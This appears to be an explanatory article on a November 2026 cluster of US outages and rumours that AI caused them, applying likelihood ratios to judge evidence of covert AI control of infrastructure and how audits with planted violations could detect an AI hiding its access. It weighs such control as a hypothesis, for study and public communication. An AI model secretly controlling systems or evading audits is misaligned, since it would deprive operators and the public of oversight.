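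The companies still disagree about who was at fault. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router maker Juniper, says its device did exactly what L3Harris had configured it to do (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). But the later accounts agree that network equipment flooded an ageing system with data, and none mentions AI. To rule out an AI role completely, an auditor would need the record of who or what wrote the router's configuration.

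### Mullin's remark and the official denials

On 16 November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI", using the administration's term for AI. He was relying on a technology industry contact he didn't name. Lichtenberg reports that the contact thought software that writes code and repairs itself might work too fast for other systems to cope with.

This theory is about software changing too fast and doesn't require an AI to have seized control of anything. In the same interview, Mullin said he was 98% certain there was no cyberattack and called the incidents unrelated. But a headline on Lichtenberg's article described bank accounts and airline tickets as "under attack from rogue AI", which Mullin hadn't said.

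Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton was firmer, saying on 17 November, "This is not a cyberattack" (Lund, 2026, *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns*). He linked the NSA outage to urgent patching of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, after AI helped find serious flaws in it. The NSA's statement mentioned only scheduled maintenance, but that can include installing a patch, so the two explanations are compatible.

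The next day, Clayton, Mullin and the FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, all told a House committee that they had no sign of an attack. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that FBI cyber teams had worked on the incidents from the start, which makes the officials' statement more informative than one from people who hadn't looked. But even if no foreign power attacked, an AI tool could still have written a faulty update.

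Hackers also breached an unclassified CIA system that month, according to an unnamed source in a later version of the article by Grantham-Philips and colleagues. That breach wasn't one of the outages. Intruders who want to keep their access usually avoid breaking things, so an outage is a poor sign of covert control.

### Was it too much of a coincidence?

Senator Josh Hawley said it would be "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world" if the outages weren't connected. House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries said it was unclear whether there was "some malignant activity" and asked for briefings. Gary Marcus, a prominent AI critic, doubted that the companies were being fully candid and said he had the same intuition as Mullin's contact.

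Marcus is right that the public has seen little more than press statements. Hawley's argument is weaker. Downdetector, a website where users report outages, received nearly 6 million US reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But it counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, when five is typical (Walker, 2026, *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*).

Five major outages every 30 days is about 1.2 a week. If they occur independently, three or more will fall in the same week about once every nine weeks. Downdetector's count may not include events such as the NSA outage, so this calculation doesn't give the odds of the whole November cluster, but it does show that a few large outages in one week are fairly ordinary.

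The list also grew because people were looking for outages. ABC News notes that a few thousand of Apple's hundreds of millions of users reported problems, which might not have made national news in another week. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the incidents had very little in common. She compared them to a broken traffic light that causes gridlock across a neighbourhood.

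Some outages may still share a cause. Senator Mark Warner said there was good reason to believe they were unintended consequences of efforts to make systems safer. If many organisations rush to patch their systems at the same time, several can fail in the same week without any attacker or hidden AI.

### Bots and rumours

*Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) reports an analysis by the monitoring firm PeakMetrics, which found that suspected bots posted about 30% of the messages promoting conspiracy theories about several of the outages. Some of the bots spread identical posts, and a fabricated statement attributed to JPMorgan's chief executive fuelled speculation about North Korean and Russian hackers.

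The 30% figure may overstate the importance of bots. During an outage at the software company Workday, bots accounted for 34% of conspiracy posts and 27% of other posts. Most of the conspiracy posts came from accounts that PeakMetrics didn't classify as bots, and it couldn't establish who ran the suspected bots. Bots can also repeat true statements, so their presence doesn't make a claim false.

Rumours can do harm even when few people believe them. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) says that Russia's influence operations now mostly try to change what people talk about. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) reports that the November outages set off panic buying.

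### Separating the roles AI could have played

| Possible role | Public evidence from November | Records that would settle it | Are they public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI controlled the system | None | Command logs, account registers and change records | No |
| An attacker used AI | None; the FBI found no malicious activity | Login and network logs, and the FBI's findings | Only officials' summaries |
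| AI wrote the faulty code | An unnamed contact's theory | Code history showing the tool and reviewer for each change | No |
| AI found flaws that led to hurried patching | Clayton's account of the NSA outage | Flaw notices, patch tickets, and times of installation and failure | Only the notices |

Hurried patching is the best-supported role, at least for the NSA. It may not explain the others, because Microsoft hasn't said what its summer network fix was for and the FAA was replacing old telephone lines. The role of AI-written code is harder to assess. Microsoft's denial probably means that no AI agent triggered the outage, but it leaves open whether a programmer used AI to help write the defective fix.

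Marcus suggested that outside researchers could investigate using public logs. This would work for some questions. Public archives of internet routes, for example, can show when a company's network disappeared from the internet, but not which person or program inside the company gave the command.

### How much should an outage change the probability?

A piece of evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The ratio between those two chances shows how far to update:

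new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance if it is false)

Suppose someone starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 that an AI secretly controls a particular company's systems, an illustrative number that nobody has measured. The odds are then 1 to 9,999. If the company has an outage, and an outage is twice as likely under covert control, the odds become 2 to 9,999, or a probability of about 2 in 10,000. The probability has doubled, but the claim is still almost certainly false.

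Suppose a log that the AI couldn't alter contains a command nobody can explain, and such an entry is 500 times more likely if the AI secretly controls the infrastructure than if it doesn't. The odds of covert control rise from 1:9,999 to 500:9,999, a probability of about 5%. The claim is still probably false, but that probability is high enough to justify an urgent investigation.

A ratio of 500 is justified only after careful checking. It would be right if an unexplained command turned up at half of the companies under covert AI control and at one in 1,000 of the rest. Before staff have ruled out engineers' tests, protection trips and missing grants, perhaps one ordinary company in ten would have such a command. The ratio would then be only 5, and the probability of covert AI control about 5 in 10,000. The figure for ordinary companies must also include those with human intruders, who can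 leave the same trace.

The starting probability matters a great deal.

| Starting probability | After an outage (ratio 2) | After an unexplained command (ratio 500) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | About 5% |
| 1 in 100 | About 2% | About 83% |

People who began with different views of how likely the claim was can therefore still disagree after seeing the same outage. They should at least be able to agree that the command log is much better evidence than the outage.

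A chatbot's confession that it controls infrastructure has a likelihood ratio close to 1. If leading questions produce a confession from 5% of chatbots with access and 5% of those without, a confession doesn't change the probability that the chatbot has access.

If each outage doubles the odds, five outages multiply them by 32 (2^5), raising 1 in 10,000 to about 0.3%. This calculation is valid only if the outages are independent and all concern the same claim, such as one AI controlling all five companies. A rush to patch could cause several outages at once, so the real multiplier would be smaller. It will shrink further if ordinary outages become more common, as Clayton expects. He said, "We are going to have glitches, gaps, interruptions in service" (Francis, 2026, *Trump Spy Chief Gives Chilling Warning About More Outages*).

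### What a clean audit can say

The more likely an audit is to detect covert control, the more a clean result lowers the probability that such control exists. Suppose an audit would detect covert control 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean result is then one-fifth as likely with covert control as without it, so a probability of 1 in 10,000 falls to about 1 in 50,000. If an unexplained command had already raised the probability to 5%, a clean follow-up audit would lower it to about 1%. An audit with only a 20% chance of detecting covert control would lower it from 5% to about 4%.

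The auditor can estimate the detection rate by having someone else plant violations in a test copy of the records. Finding eight out of ten suggests a rate of about 80%, though ten is a small sample. An AI that was hiding might be harder to find than a planted violation, so the real rate may be lower.

An auditor who finds no problems can report that every recorded command at 12 substations in October matched a known sender, that the gateway blocked all the forbidden commands the auditor tried, and that the meters agreed with the logs. These findings don't prove that no AI controls the grid, because they don't cover other sites or later months, and the audit could miss an AI that had access but never used it.

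### Reporting an undecidable claim

The probability of an "undecidable" claim can be far from 50%. Outsiders can't conclusively determine whether AI-written code contributed to JPMorgan's outage, because they can't see the code's history. They also can't determine whether a secret AI controlled the bank's systems, but secret control is far less likely. A report should therefore give a rough probability, or at least the most likely explanation, alongside the verdict.

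Consider a battery that changed its output with no matching command in the gateway's log. A useful public notice might read:

> The battery at Site A changed its output at 4:20 pm on 12 November, and the gateway has no record of a command. The most likely cause is the battery's own protection system, but engineers have not confirmed this. They are checking the site controller's event log and will publish the result by Friday. The site will remain under local control until then.

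The notice states what is still unexplained and when the operator will provide more information. It doesn't mention a secret AI, because there is no specific evidence of one. If the rumour is already widespread, the operator should address it directly after stating the facts.

Speed also matters, since speculative posts about Microsoft's outage nearly tripled on the second day, Sabin reports. Within hours, an operator can publish the time of the failure and the systems affected, then label any suspected cause as provisional. Officials should avoid passing on theories from unnamed contacts. Matishak notes that Duffy and Mullin's differing explanations undercut the government's attempts to reassure people.

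Reassurance can also be too strong or too vague. Taken literally, Mullin's "98 percent" leaves a one in 50 chance of an attack by a foreign adversary. "No evidence of an attack" is more useful when investigators list the logs they checked, the period covered, and any records they couldn't get.
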